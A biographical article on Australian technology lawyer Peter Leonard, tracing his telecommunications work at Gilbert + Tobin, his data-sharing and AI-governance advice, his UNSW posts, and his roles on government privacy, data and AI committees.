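# Peter Leonard: Australian technology lawyer, data consultant and professor of practice

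## Telecommunications law and the Gilbert + Tobin years

Peter Leonard is an Australian lawyer and business consultant who specialises in communications, data and artificial intelligence. For 28 years he led the technology and data practice of Gilbert + Tobin, a Sydney commercial law firm. He began there as Australia was opening its telephone market to competition, and his early clients were companies trying to enter that market.

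Leonard has an honours degree in economics and a master's degree in law from the University of Sydney. The Org's *Peter Leonard*, an online directory entry, gives the master's subject as law and economics. He became a partner at Gilbert + Tobin in about 1989 and retired from the partnership in 2017, but stayed on as a part-time consultant. Since then he has worked mainly through Data Synergies, his data and AI consultancy. He also became a part-time professor of practice at the business school of the University of New South Wales (UNSW), a post for people with professional experience rather than an academic research career. By April 2026, conference organiser Terrapinn's *Peter Leonard* (2026) listed him as an adjunct professor in UNSW's law faculty, an appointment The Org dates to January 2025.

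Most of this outline comes from short biographies that Leonard probably supplied himself. UNSW's version has nearly the same wording as the speaker's note in the Law Society of NSW's *Professional Competency in the Current Climate* (2021), so where the two agree they count as one source. There are independent sources for the founding of the firm, some of his publications and one of his awards.

### The end of the telephone monopoly

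For most of the twentieth century, the government owned Australia's only domestic telephone company. The Telecommunications Act 1975 made it a separate statutory body, Telecom, with the exclusive right to build and maintain the network. Telecom also set equipment standards through by-laws, so a business needed Telecom's permission to attach its own line or switchboard. A second government body, the Overseas Telecommunications Commission, handled international calls.

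In the early 1980s a government inquiry, the Davidson Committee, argued for much more private involvement and for Telecom to stop using profitable services to pay for unprofitable ones that governments had asked for. The Productivity Commission, the Australian government's economic advisory body, identifies the policy changes of 1991 and 1997 as the main ones and describes the years between as "managed competition". In 1991 the government allowed a single rival, Optus Communications, to build a general network to compete with Telecom's. In July 1997 it removed the limit on the number of carriers. By then Telecom had merged with the overseas body and become Telstra, the name used from here on.

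Under its monopoly, Telecom owned both ends of every call, so its engineers and accountants could handle connections internally without a contract. After 1991, connecting two companies' networks meant settling where they joined, what each company paid the other, and what happened when they disagreed. These questions were settled through statutes, carrier licences, access agreements and arbitration, and the companies on both sides needed lawyers who understood how a telephone network worked.

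### One call across two networks

Suppose a business in Sydney has chosen Optus for its long-distance calls and rings a household in Melbourne. In the early 1990s Optus had no wires into most buildings, so the call starts on Telstra's copper line. The caller dials a short prefix that marks the call for Optus. Telstra's local exchange reads the prefix and passes the call to Optus at a point of interconnection, where the two companies have joined their equipment. Optus carries the call to Melbourne on its long-distance network, then has to hand it back to Telstra because only Telstra has a wire to the household.

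Interconnection is the set of technical and commercial terms for these hand-overs, and the price matters most. In an invented example, Optus charges the business 20 cents a minute and Telstra charges Optus 5 cents a minute at each end, which leaves Optus 10 cents for its network, billing and profit. If Telstra raises its charge to 9 cents at each end, Optus has 2 cents left. Telstra can drive Optus out this way without changing its own retail price, and in the meantime it collects 18 of every 20 cents that Optus's customers pay.

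Ordinary bargaining would not have fixed this, because a new carrier whose customers can ring only each other has almost nothing to sell, while an incumbent loses very little by refusing to connect with a tiny network. The 1991 legislation therefore gave carriers a right to interconnect and a specialist regulator, AUSTEL, the power to arbitrate disputes. Australia's general competition regulator took over the disputes in 1997. Lawyers for new entrants had to argue about costs as much as rights, since the usual dispute was over how much it cost Telstra to carry a minute of another carrier's call.

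Number portability becomes a problem when customers change carriers. Suppose the Sydney business later leaves Telstra altogether for a new carrier that has laid its own cable in the street, and the Melbourne household calls back on the old number. The leading digits of a telephone number traditionally identified an exchange, and these still lead to a Telstra exchange that no longer serves the business. Unless the networks can redirect such calls, the business has to take a new number, tell all its customers and reprint its stationery. Many businesses would stay with Telstra to avoid that.

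This problem has two usual remedies. The old exchange can forward the call, which is quick to set up but leaves the new carrier dependent on its rival for every incoming call. Or the network where the call starts can check a database to find which carrier now serves the number and send the call straight there. This is cleaner but costs more to build. Either way, the rules must specify who pays, how quickly the losing carrier must release a number, and what proof it can demand that the customer asked to leave. Mobile customers in Australia gained the right to keep their numbers in September 2001.

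All of this depends on technical interoperability, which means that equipment on the two networks uses the same signals in the same way. The exchanges have to pass on the number dialled, whether the line is busy, when the household answers and when either side hangs up. Charging starts from the answer signal, so if the two networks record it differently, the companies' bills will not match, and over millions of calls the difference can grow large enough to cause a lawsuit. Engineers draft the standards, but a contract or a regulator has to determine which standards bind which company, and who pays when an upgrade on one network forces an upgrade on the other.

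### Leonard's work for the new carriers

*Peter Leonard*, a biographical note by the legal publisher LexisNexis, describes him as one of the first Australian lawyers to specialise in technology, media and telecommunications. He worked with AAP Telecommunications and later with Optus to establish competition, and was "closely involved" in developing the frameworks and standards for interconnection, portability and interoperability.

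AAP Telecommunications, an offshoot of the news agency Australian Associated Press, could not build a general network of its own before 1997, so it sold services over capacity that it got from the licensed carriers. Optus had a licence and a network, but needed terms for connecting that network to Telstra's. Acting for both would have shown a lawyer the two ways into the market, as a wholesale customer of the incumbent and as a rival carrier. Leonard's training in economics was an advantage because much depended on the pricing of access.

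The extent of his role is harder to judge. LexisNexis' note gives no dates for the work and names no agreement or standard that he drafted. Gilbert + Tobin co-founder Danny Gilbert has separately recalled that the firm acted for Optus, which confirms the client but not Leonard's role.

His publications are better evidence that he knew the field early. In March 1991, some months before Optus won its licence, he published *Telecommunications regulation in Australia and New Zealand* in *The Computer Law and Security Report* (Leonard, 1991). The article described how both countries were loosening control of their telephone industries, and covered new equipment markets, rising demand for new services and the restrictions that still kept competitors out.

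He is also co-author, with Angus Henderson, of *Communications Law and Policy in Australia* (1987), a standard loose-leaf reference work for which the publisher sends out replacement pages six times a year as the law changes. The service began in 1987, before Gilbert + Tobin existed. If Leonard wrote for it from the start, he was a communications specialist before he joined the firm, but the publisher's catalogue lists only the current authors and the starting year, which does not prove that he did. A library record for the edition by Leonard and Henderson (2002) lists four volumes. LexisNexis' *Communications Law and Policy in Australia* now covers broadcasting, radiocommunications and telecommunications, and includes statutes as recent as the Online Safety Act 2021.

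According to LexisNexis' biographical note, Leonard also wrote codes of practice for the radiocommunications and media sectors. Australian communications law leaves much of its detail to codes that industry drafts itself. Once the regulator registers a code, it can act against companies that break it, so the drafter has to write rules that competing companies will accept and the regulator can enforce. The note doesn't give titles or dates for Leonard's codes.

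Around 2010, Leonard wrote about a later version of the carrier's problem in a *Communications Law Bulletin* article on "safe harbours" for internet intermediaries. These rules protect a company from liability for material that others send or store through its services, if it meets certain conditions. Leonard compared the Australian provisions, in copyright and broadcasting law, with those of the United States and the European Union. The article is listed in CAMLA's index, *Communications Law Bulletin issues 21 to 30*.

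### What "founding partner" means

Leonard's biographies generally call him a founding partner of Gilbert + Tobin. He went slightly further in evidence to the Parliament of Victoria's *Inquiry into workplace surveillance* (2024), describing himself as "a co-founder" who had led the data and technology practice for 28 years. However, Lawyers Weekly's *Gilbert + Tobin* names only two founders, Danny Gilbert and Tony Tobin.

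Gilbert's own account largely explains this. In *Danny Gilbert AM*, a 2023 interview with Rob Langton for *The Property Development Review*, he said that he and Tobin opened the firm in January 1988 with their existing clients. Their "big break" was a part in the litigation over Fairfax, the newspaper company. At about the end of the first year they took stock and approached "a few other blokes that I'd known around the place". The telephone market was about to open, so they decided to build a telecommunications division, "and next thing you know we're acting for Optus", though Optus did not win its licence until late 1991. A media practice followed, which acted for Kerry Packer's interests and the television network Channel Nine.

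Gilbert does not name the people he approached, but the dates suggest that Leonard was among them. Counting back 28 years from his retirement in 2017 gives 1989, about a year after the firm opened. This is consistent with UNSW's biography, which describes him as leading the practice while the firm grew from four partners to more than eighty. If there were four partners when he started, he was probably the third or fourth. "Founding partner" is therefore a fair description, though "co-founder" is looser because he seems to have arrived about a year after the firm opened.

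Gilbert recalled that the firm had only ten or twelve partners in about 2001, when it decided to build a general corporate practice and compete with much older firms. Some partners opposed the plan because they thought the firm had already succeeded as a specialist in media and technology. By his figures, about nine-tenths of the firm's growth from four partners to eighty came after that decision, so the growth reflects the corporate expansion more than Leonard's practice. In the firm's first dozen years, though, his field was close to the centre of its business. Gilbert + Tobin describes technology work as its "starting point" in its own text for *Technology and Digital*, part of the Chambers directory of law firms. By Gilbert's account, it was the first speciality the firm set out to build, after a year of other work.

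### Professional recognition

Leonard's best-documented honour is the title of Communications Ambassador, which Communications Alliance, the main industry body for Australian telecommunications, awards each year. The award recognises a person's leadership and contribution to the industry's "cooperative development and growth", according to iiNet (2011), an internet provider whose chief executive had won it. Communications Alliance's *2023 ACOMM Award Winners Announced* (2023) lists Leonard and Patrick Fair, another communications lawyer, as joint winners. John Stanton, the body's chief executive, said that the judges could not choose between the two. He praised the advice both had given to governments, regulators and carriers over several decades.

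According to IAPP's *Peter Leonard*, a note by an association of privacy professionals, Leonard also won the title in 2012 and was the first practising lawyer to do so. LexisNexis gives the same year. Only these biographies support the 2012 award. Optus (2012) confirms that the ceremony took place, announcing its own prizes from it on 27 July, but does not mention the Ambassador, and the 2023 release does not refer to any previous win by Leonard. He probably did win twice, because 2012 is unlikely to be a slip for 2023. IAPP's note still describes him as a partner at Gilbert + Tobin, which he stopped being in 2017, so it was written years before the joint award.

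Sources also differ on his award from Best Lawyers, a directory that ranks lawyers by the votes of other lawyers. CPO Magazine's *Peter Leonard* lists him as its Sydney Information Technology Lawyer of the Year for 2017, while LexisNexis' note lists a Sydney technology lawyer award for 2016. These may well be the same award, announced in 2016 for 2017. Best Lawyers also listed him in seven fields of practice, including telecommunications, privacy and data security, outsourcing, and defamation and media law.

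## Data Synergies, data-sharing projects and UNSW

Leonard told the Parliament of Victoria in 2024 that he had left the partnership in 2017 because he was dissatisfied that clients asked him whether something was legal rather than whether it was "responsible and trustworthy". He wanted to advise the same kinds of business on the second question instead.

In a 2023 podcast, UNSW's *The Business of AI (Episode 3)*, Leonard said that advanced data analytics had made up most of his work for ten years. His focus therefore shifted in about 2013, while he was still a partner.

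### The consultancy

Data Synergies sells both business and legal advice. According to an August 2020 biography from the Law Society of NSW, Leonard helps companies and government agencies plan projects that use AI or sensitive data, writes their rules for automated decisions, and deals with regulators in Australia, New Zealand and Southeast Asia. Law Society of NSW's *About our presenter* (2019) lists analytics providers, large companies and government agencies among his clients. Other lawyers also hire him, including his old firm. IMD, a Swiss business school that has published his work, says he often assists law firms and in-house counsel on complicated deals.

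UNSW's profile shows how his advice goes beyond legality. He designs data systems that protect confidential records and stop clients from drawing conclusions about people that would lose those people's trust. For example, a retailer might lawfully infer from shopping records that a customer is pregnant, but still be unwise to do so.

Leonard has also sat on company boards. LexisNexis lists two medical technology companies, iProcedures and Enome, along with Iridium Satellite Australia and Allscripts Healthcare IT Australia. He was chair of Dynamic Crowd Measurement by August 2020, and The Org lists him as a director of Elker, a platform for communication between individuals and leaders. These roles all come from biographies and directories that don't give appointment dates.

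### Quantium's data partnerships

According to LexisNexis' note, Leonard advised the Australian data analytics company Quantium on "establishing all its major data partnerships", including those with Woolworths, National Australia Bank (NAB), News Corporation and Foxtel. All four began before he left the Gilbert + Tobin partnership, so they belong to his work there rather than at Data Synergies.

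The NAB partnership was running by January 2012, when NAB (2012) published an index of online retail sales built with Quantium from up to two million non-cash transactions a day. In May 2013 the supermarket group Woolworths bought half of Quantium. Of the four deals, only this one has independent evidence of Leonard's role. Lawyers Weekly's *Woolworths makes analytical acquisition* (2013) names him and Deborah Johns, a corporate partner, as leading the Gilbert + Tobin team that acted for Quantium.

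The purchase raised the question of whether Woolworths would gain access to other clients' data. Quantium already analysed the card spending of two million NAB customers and held data from Qantas and eBay, according to AdNews' *Woolworths fires big data warning shot*, and three Woolworths executives were about to join its board. Woolworths had eight million members in its loyalty scheme. Quantium director Tony Davis promised that the company would not share client data with Woolworths "in any way", as IAPP's *Woolworths partners with analytics company* (2013) reported. Such a promise needs contracts that set out who at Quantium may see each client's data and what the new half-owner may ask for.

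The Foxtel deal followed in October 2014. MCN, Foxtel's advertising sales company, recorded viewing in a panel of 110,000 pay-television homes. *MCN and Quantium strike data deal* (McIntyre, 2014) described how Quantium would combine those viewing records with card-spending records from which it had removed customers' names. Advertisers, who had previously relied on age groups or on what people said they bought, could then choose programmes by what viewers actually bought.

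News Corporation's Australian arm announced its own version, News Connect, in July 2015, as Mediaweek reported in *News Corp Australia announces series of commercial launches* (2015). It combined data on seven million readers with Quantium's Woolworths and NAB records, according to AdNews' *News Corp Upfronts*. Cameron King, who ran digital sales strategy at News Corp, told Ward in *News Connect* that the company matched the readers it could identify, then used those matches to model what its anonymous readers were likely to buy. Someone might see advertisements for cat food because her reading habits resemble those of people who buy it, even if nobody has a record of her shopping.

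Removing names addresses one privacy concern, but a bank customer could still be surprised to learn that her card purchases help decide which advertisements other people see. Although Leonard did not link his later dissatisfaction to any particular client, these deals raise the question he said clients weren't asking.

### Linking records through a third party

According to LexisNexis' note, Leonard also advised Westpac, another large bank, on setting up the Data Republic platform and a "trusted third party" called Databank. This work, too, predated his retirement. Data Republic was a separate start-up, founded in 2014, that ran a marketplace where companies could exchange data. Westpac's venture fund, Qantas's loyalty business and NAB's venture arm all held stakes in it, CIO reported in its coverage of a $10.5 million funding round. Databank was Westpac's own service, which Westpac (2016)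 announced on 19 August 2016.

Databank stored customers' identifying details, while Data Republic handled the records of what those customers did.

Suppose a cinema chain and a pizza chain want to know whether regular film-goers buy more pizza. Maria is a customer of both. The cinema gives her the code C42 and splits her record into two files. One pairs the code with her email address, and the other pairs it with "three films a month". The pizza chain does the same with the code P17 and "$60 a month". Both chains send the email files to Databank, which acts as the identity keeper, and the files of habits to Data Republic, which acts as a separate analyst.

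The keeper sees that C42 and P17 share an email address, and tells the analyst only that the two codes belong together. The analyst combines the film and pizza habits recorded under those codes, does the same for every other shared customer, and reports averages to the chains. The keeper knows that Maria uses both businesses, but not what she buys. The analyst can see that one customer sees three films and spends $60 on pizza, but doesn't know who that is. Neither chain sees the other's customer records.

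The arrangement can still reveal personal information. If the analyst returned results customer by customer, with the original codes attached, the cinema could look up C42 in its own files and learn about Maria's pizza. Using new codes for each project and releasing only group results prevents this. Averages can also reveal what one person spends. Suppose one report shows that 51 customers spend an average of $40 each, and a second shows an average of $39.60 for the same group without Maria. The totals are $2,040 and $1,980, so Maria spends $60. A minimum group size would not prevent this, because both groups are large. Somebody has to compare each new report with the earlier ones before releasing it.

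These are technical and operational controls, and the operational ones also include separate staff for the two roles and a log of who opened which file. Contracts have to cover the rest by forbidding attempts to identify people, limiting the purposes for which anyone may use the results, setting a date for deletion, and giving each company a right to audit the others. Only a contract and the threat of being caught stop the keeper and the analyst from pooling their files, which would undo the whole scheme. In Westpac's case the two were connected, since the bank's fund owned part of Data Republic. Leonard told the Victorian inquiry that privacy regulation now distinguishes effectively anonymous information from personal information on the basis of technical, operational and legal controls together.

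Data Republic called in administrators in May 2021 after failing to raise capital, and a rival, Ixup, bought its assets for $3 million (Arboleda, 2021, *Software firm Ixup acquires assets of collapsed Data Republic for $3 million*).

### Voluntary guidance and the essay on responsible humans

After leaving the partnership, Leonard also worked on industry guidance. *Good Data Practice* is a 20-page guide for companies that sell internet-connected devices and services to consumers, such as home cameras and speakers. It sets out seven principles, including collecting no more data than necessary and giving customers control over it. LexisNexis' note names Leonard as the guide's author, but The Internet of All Things, a technology website, credits a working group of the IoT Alliance Australia, an industry body. Leonard chaired the group, which took advice from staff of the competition and privacy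 regulators. The group probably wrote the guide together, with Leonard as the main author.

The guide was voluntary, and Gilbert + Tobin described it as an approach to self-regulation. IoT Hub, in *Best practice guide to consumer IoT services launched*, doubted that it would do much about the poor security of the devices themselves. Leonard said at the launch that industry could take the lead, "but only through good engagement with consumers and regulators", according to the Consumers' Federation of Australia's *Launch of Good Data Practice*. LexisNexis' note also credits him with the Australian report in the Asian Business Law Institute's study of cross-border data transfers.

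Leonard's fullest statement on how organisations should govern AI internally is *Ensuring that responsible humans make good AI*, a December 2020 essay for the IAPP's readership of privacy professionals. A longer version with the same title appeared on 3 February 2021 on the website of SCL, a British society for technology law.

Leonard started from the view that an automated system consists of people as well as data and code. People choose which records to link, decide whether the output is reliable enough, and decide where to use it, so they are responsible for what follows. No system is safe for every use, any more than a scalpel is, and somebody has to know which uses are safe and tell the users. He thought the many statements of AI ethics published by then were somewhat useful as checklists, but that writers had said far too little about how an organisation puts them into practice.

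He set four requirements. Suppose an insurer buys software that flags suspicious claims:

- **Informed boards.** The directors and senior managers know what the law and the public expect of the insurer, and what could go wrong with the software.
- **Empowered individuals.** A named manager with the right skills is responsible for the software and has the authority to switch it off.
- **Usable tools.** The manager has a reliable way to check the software, such as a test of whether it flags honest customers from some suburbs more often than others.
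- **Integration into everyday practice.** Staff run that test whenever they update the software, as part of the ordinary routine for a release.

The argument depends mostly on the second requirement. Leonard warned that an organisation that calls itself accountable but makes nobody in particular responsible often has no real accountability. He added that people make worse decisions when somebody else bears the consequences.

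All this depends on a firm's willingness, however. An insurer that profits from rejecting honest claims can appoint a manager with no real power and adopt a test that it will always pass. In the IAPP version, Leonard relied mostly on the market to solve this problem, arguing that well-governed firms would gain an advantage and the laggards would be "left behind". But he also accepted in that essay that firms will keep their analytics methods secret for good commercial reasons. This is hard to reconcile with his market argument, because customers can't reward good governance that they can't see.

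In the SCL version, Leonard gives a better answer by comparing AI with large building projects, whose developers must by law assess the environmental impact and publish the result. He wrote that nobody expects the developer of an industrial estate to rely on a statement of ethical principles alone, and that the law could require a similar assessment for automated systems. He left open which systems would need one and whether the developer, the deployer or the user would carry it out. Such a duty would bind unwilling firms, but they could still do the assessments badly, and the same trade secrets would hinder publication.

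Governments can also be unwilling. In an article published by IMD, Leonard called Robodebt, the Australian government's automated scheme to recover welfare overpayments, "clearly illegal" as implemented. The government came under pressure from a court after the scheme had done harm, and it settled a class action at a reported cost of $1.2 billion.

Leonard wrote the essay two years before ChatGPT's release, and much of it assumes that software has a definite purpose and is safe when used as its designers intended. A general-purpose chatbot has no such definite purpose. In the 2023 podcast, he discussed hospital staff who might paste patient notes into ChatGPT to draft discharge summaries. He said a careful doctor would catch the mistakes in the draft, but by then the hospital would already have disclosed the patient's record to an outside company.

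### Teaching and writing at UNSW

Leonard was a professor of practice at UNSW Business School by June 2019. He was probably appointed after 2017, because LexisNexis' note, written after he left the partnership that year, mentions no university post. The role was part-time and split between two schools. In 2020 he worked in the School of Taxation and Business Law and the information systems school. By March 2022, Management and Governance had replaced Taxation and Business Law.

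He taught an intensive MBA course called Law, Regulation and Ethics in 2019 and was due to teach it again in 2020, according to a July 2020 biography from the Law Society of NSW. He also gave a masterclass on AI law and ethics at a New South Wales government summit in December 2019 and again in May 2020.

Most of his writing for the university was for managers. BusinessThink, the business school's online magazine, lists ten items under his name, on subjects including the law behind Australia's COVID contact-tracing app, the surveillance of remote workers and the legal risks of generative AI. They are short explanatory pieces rather than research, and at least one, *Protecting your privacy*, is a report of the podcast. In UNSW's *The growing data privacy debate* (2022), he drew on his consulting to point out that many companies had designed their business models and data systems without privacy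 in mind, and now had to rebuild them at great expense.

On the podcast, Leonard also responded to the 2023 calls to pause AI development, saying he saw "zero chance of a pause". Goldman Sachs had estimated that generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 per cent, and he thought that with so much money at stake, development would continue anyway. He wanted governments to sponsor responsible uses and set an example for private companies. Mary-Anne Williams, a UNSW professor of innovation, agreed that a pause was unlikely but thought it was a good idea, because society needed time to work out what the technology meant.

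Leonard is probably now an adjunct professor in the law faculty, where The Org lists him in the School of Private and Commercial Law. The law appointment dates from January 2025, but ADMA, a marketing industry association, still called him a professor of practice at the business school on its page for a conference that year. He may have held both posts for a time, or ADMA may have reused an old biography.

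## Committee, advisory and professional-association roles

Leonard has also sat on four government committees that deal with privacy, data or AI. They can only give advice and cannot block projects or make rules, but officials must consult two of them before acting. State agencies in New South Wales (NSW) must send their riskiest AI systems to the AI Review Committee, and a federal official must consult the Data Standards Advisory Committee before changing certain technical standards. The NSW Information and Privacy Advisory Committee and the National Data Advisory Council advise commissioners more generally.

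### The NSW AI Review Committee

Leonard's biographies use two names for what is almost certainly the same committee: "Artificial Intelligence Review Committee" (UNSW) and "AI Advisory Committee" (ADMA, 2025). In 2021 the state government appointed Leonard and ten others to the NSW Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (InnovationAus' *Ian Oppermann on govt AI assurance frameworks*). By April 2024 the state's customer service department was using the name AI Review Committee in written answers to Parliament (NSW Department of Customer Service's *Answers to Questions on Notice* (2024)). Four of the founding members still sit on the committee. The federal government's AI Review Committee, which the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced in June 2026, is a separate body.

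The committee grew out of the state's AI strategy rather than an Act of Parliament. Its first task, according to iTnews' *NSW govt names inaugural AI committee members*, was to help write an assurance framework, a method for rating the risk of an AI project by the data it uses and the decisions it produces. A government circular made the framework compulsory from March 2022. An agency rated its own project, took steps to reduce the risks, and had to submit the assessment to the committee if the remaining risk was mid-range or higher.

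Brookes reported in *NSW govt to refresh AI framework* that the committee passed a dozen projects in its first year, all of which needed changes first. They included health and emergency services projects, and a facial-matching system that Service NSW, the state's government services agency, used to speed up background checks on people who work with children. Agencies seem to have treated the review as one they had to pass, even though the committee only gave advice. Without details of the changes, it is hard to tell how much difference the review made.

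The current procedure dates from January 2026, according to techpartner.news' *Australian government establishes committee to oversee agency AI use*. The NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* gives the example of a public chatbot that helps people apply for government services.

Digital NSW's *AI for public servants* says the agency can run its first assessment while the chatbot is still an idea. Staff answer a set of questions, which should take less than half an hour, and the answers determine the risk level. The chatbot rates as high risk because it could collect sensitive personal information and influence the advice people receive. The agency must then carry out a privacy impact assessment and cyber security and legal reviews, and meet accessibility requirements. These safeguards are all mandatory, according to Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment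 Framework*, although a further set of questions about other risks is optional.

After sign-off, the agency files the assessment, enters the chatbot in its AI register and refers it to the committee. The committee advises, but the agency still makes the decision and is responsible for the result, under the terms in Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee*. If the agency later gives the chatbot a new purpose, such as recommending which applications to approve, it must repeat the assessment.

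After a revision in 2024, the committee considered higher-risk AI projects expected to cost more than $5 million, according to the NSW Government's *New AI framework upholds safe use of transformative technology*. InnovationAus reported in *NSW government sets up centralised AI office* that a similar cost threshold still applied in September 2025. A cheap chatbot could therefore have escaped review even if thousands of people relied on its answers. Agencies must now refer any system that the framework rates as high or critical risk.

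Leonard probably left before the new procedure began. On 3 September 2025 Edward Santow, a founding member and former human rights commissioner, became the committee's first independent chair, and the NSW Government appointed seven new members. A year later, Digital NSW's list of 12 members did not include Leonard. In May 2026 his biography in the Office of the National Data Commissioner's *The National Data Advisory Council* still mentioned the committee, but the biography was probably out of date. He had served for longer than one term if the government kept to the two-year maximum term reported in iTnews' *NSW govt calls on AI experts to join new committee*.

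### Privacy advice in NSW

The Information and Privacy Advisory Committee has a firmer legal basis, because section 60 of the state's Privacy and Personal Information Protection Act 1998 establishes it. Under section 61, it advises the Information Commissioner and the Privacy Commissioner on matters relevant to their functions, and advises ministers on whatever they refer to it. It has no say in how the commissioners run their office.

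The Act provides for six part-time members besides the two commissioners. Two are senior public servants, two are outsiders who know about access to government information, and two are outsiders who know about privacy. Information and Privacy Commission NSW's *Information and Privacy Advisory Committee Membership and Charter* (2023) provides for four meetings a year of about two hours each. In 2022 the pay was $2,000 a year.

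The NSW government appointed the Information and Privacy Advisory Committee in December 2020, according to GovTech Review's *NSW Govt forms Information and Privacy Committee* (2020). The committee's *Future Directions and Work Priorities* (2021) lists Leonard as a member. UNSW describes him as one of the committee's two business members, which is consistent with that list. The other is Malcolm Crompton, a former federal privacy commissioner who founded a privacy consultancy.

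One of the committee's first jobs was to advise on the privacy and information-access aspects of bids to the state's $1.6 billion Digital Restart Fund. Leonard and Ian Oppermann, the state's chief data scientist, also sat on the AI committee, which Oppermann chaired. According to the 2021 paper, the privacy committee's task was to improve how the state upholds people's legal rights to information and privacy. The AI committee was to advise on the direction and ethics of the government's use of AI.

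A term lasts three years at most, so Leonard's first would have ended by about December 2023. Biographies from 2024 and 2025 still list him as a member, which suggests that the government reappointed him. It is unclear whether he is still a member. The government has since made at least one other appointment, which Sparke Helmore announced in *Chantal Tipene appointed to the Information and Privacy Advisory Committee*.

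### Federal data committees

Leonard joined the National Data Advisory Council at its meeting on 19 March 2024 and was still a member in May 2026. The Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022 set up the council to advise the National Data Commissioner, who oversees a scheme for sharing federal government data with accredited organisations such as universities. The council's subjects include ethics, technical practice and the balance between data availability and privacy.

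Much of the council's work in Leonard's time concerned the scheme's slow uptake. At his first meeting, members urged the commissioner's office to make the scheme as easy as possible to use. By March 2025 the office had introduced a shorter data-sharing agreement in response to participants' complaints. The results were still modest. According to the Department of Finance's *Data Availability and Transparency (DAT) Act* (2026), 64 requests had led to 27 instances of data sharing by the end of March 2026, four years after the Act began.

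An independent review by Stephen King, a Productivity Commission commissioner, found that the Act had not been effective and recommended letting it lapse unless Parliament amended it significantly. If Parliament does nothing, the Act will lapse on 1 April 2027 and the council will lose its legal basis. The government could still keep the council as an informal body, as it was from 2019 until the Act took effect.

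The Data Standards Advisory Committee has a narrower task but a more secure role in decision-making. It mainly deals with the Consumer Data Right, a scheme that lets customers tell a bank or energy company to share their data with another business. For this to work, both companies' computers have to format and protect the data in the same way, following standards set by an official called the Data Standards Chair.

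The Competition and Consumer Act 2010 provides for the committee. Under the scheme's rules, the Chair must consult it before making or changing a standard and must consider its advice, but does not have to follow it. The Chair may also, but need not, ask for its advice on standards for Digital ID, a system for proving one's identity online, according to the Data Standards Body's *Data Standards Advisory Committee* (2026).

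Leonard was one of two privacy representatives on the Consumer Data Right's Data Standards Advisory Committee from March to November 2024 (Federal Register of Legislation, *Competition and Consumer (Consumer Data Right—Data Standards Advisory Committee) Appointment 2024*). Oppermann, by then Data Standards Chair, appointed him for another year from 1 August 2025, this time as the only privacy representative (Federal Register of Legislation, *Competition and Consumer (Consumer Data Right—Data Standards Advisory Committee) Appointment 2025*). That committee had 18 members (Everingham, *The Gig Guide*).

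By November 2026 the Data Standards Body's Data Standards Advisory Committee was down to three members, the minimum under its terms of reference. They were Leonard, a consumer representative and the new Chair, Scott Farrell. Membership may be Leonard's most influential current government role, because he is the only privacy specialist the Chair must consult on Consumer Data Right standards.

### Professional, industry and international bodies

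Almost all the information about Leonard's other posts comes from biographies, so the dates below show when a source mentions a post rather than when he took it up or left it. The main sources are the Law Society of New South Wales biography from August 2020, the 2021 appointment notice in Tribune International's *Brightest Minds Appointed to Lead Use of Artificial Intelligence*, and later biographies from UNSW, ADMA and the Office of the National Data Commissioner.

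| Body | Leonard's post | Dates found | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law Society of NSW, Privacy and Data Committee | Chair | 2020–2021 | Past |
| Australian Computer Society, AI and Ethics Technical Committee | Chair | 2020–2021 | Past |
| IoT Alliance Australia, data workstream | Chair | 2020–2021 | Past |
| International Bar Association, Technology Committee | Global chair | Before August 2020 | Past |
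| ADMA, Regulatory and Advocacy Working Group | Chair | 2025–2026 | Current in May 2026 |
| Australian Data and Insights Association, Privacy Compliance Committee | Chair | 2026 | Current in May 2026 |

As immediate past chair of the Australian Computer Society's AI committee, Leonard helped the society, a professional body for information technology workers, develop methods for governing AI and for sharing data among several organisations. He kept a connection with the IoT Alliance after giving up the workstream, and Cyber Conference (2024) lists him on its panel for trusted technology and data.

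Leonard has also served on advisory boards for the Australian Human Rights Commission's project on technology and rights and for the NSW government's Data Analytics Centre. He sits on the National Farmers' Federation panel that certifies companies under its Farm Data Code. The panel presumably decides which companies comply, so this may be his only role on an outside body with decision-making power.

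His main international role is on the expert group on AI, data and privacy at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Both the 2024 conference biography and The Org list the role, but neither describes his contribution. The group cannot bind the OECD's member governments.

Leonard has advised governments on privacy while chairing an industry group on regulation. ADMA's members are marketers, whose work often depends on customer data. The National Data Commissioner's website lists his posts at ADMA and the Australian Data and Insights Association. The privacy committee's charter puts members' conflict-of-interest statements on the agenda of every meeting, and the Act that established the National Data Advisory Council has a section on disclosing interests to the minister or commissioner (Federal Register of Legislation (2023)).

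According to the Law Society's 2020 biography, Leonard also regularly represented the Law Council of Australia, the legal profession's national body, before federal parliamentary committees. His appearances covered communications, technology, privacy, surveillance and human rights. The biography lists no specific inquiries, and there is no independent evidence here of how often he appeared or what he argued.

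A witness for the Law Council presents the Council's position, which may differ from his own. Records of the government committees also show little of Leonard's personal views, since the National Data Advisory Council's meeting reports rarely attribute remarks to individual members. His 2024 evidence to the Victorian inquiry into workplace surveillance is a better guide to his views because he gave it on his own behalf.

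## Evidence on workplace surveillance and proposals for AI law

Leonard gave evidence by video link on 23 September 2024 to a Victorian lower house committee examining how employers monitor their staff. Such monitoring spread quickly when people began working from home during the COVID-19 pandemic, but Victoria's surveillance law had last changed significantly in 2006. The law banned cameras and listening devices in workplace toilets and change rooms, and it required consent for location tracking and for recording private conversations. The Parliament of Victoria's final report on the inquiry noted that the law covered computer monitoring only when law enforcement officers carried it out. The law therefore did not stop employers from secretly logging employees' keystrokes.

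### Why consent fails at work

Most privacy law relies on notice and consent. An organisation tells people what it will collect, and they decide whether to agree. Leonard told the Parliament of Victoria that this model was "important but outmoded and insufficient". He said that nobody has time to read all the notices and that few people know enough about the technology to judge them.

A shopper who dislikes a store's privacy notice can go elsewhere, but an employee who objects to monitoring software can refuse it mainly by resigning, which people with rent or a mortgage to pay rarely do. In LSJ's *Watching you work at home*, an interview that seems to date from late 2023, Leonard gave the example of a recent migrant with limited English who works in a Sydney warehouse. Such a worker has few other jobs to choose from and may struggle to assess what the employer wants to collect.

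Leonard concluded that employers should have to show that monitoring has a legitimate purpose and is reasonable, necessary and proportionate to that purpose. This means asking whether a less intrusive method would work and whether the benefit is worth the loss of privacy. He would keep the requirement for advance notice, because software on a work laptop can rarely separate work from private use, but notice alone would no longer make monitoring lawful.

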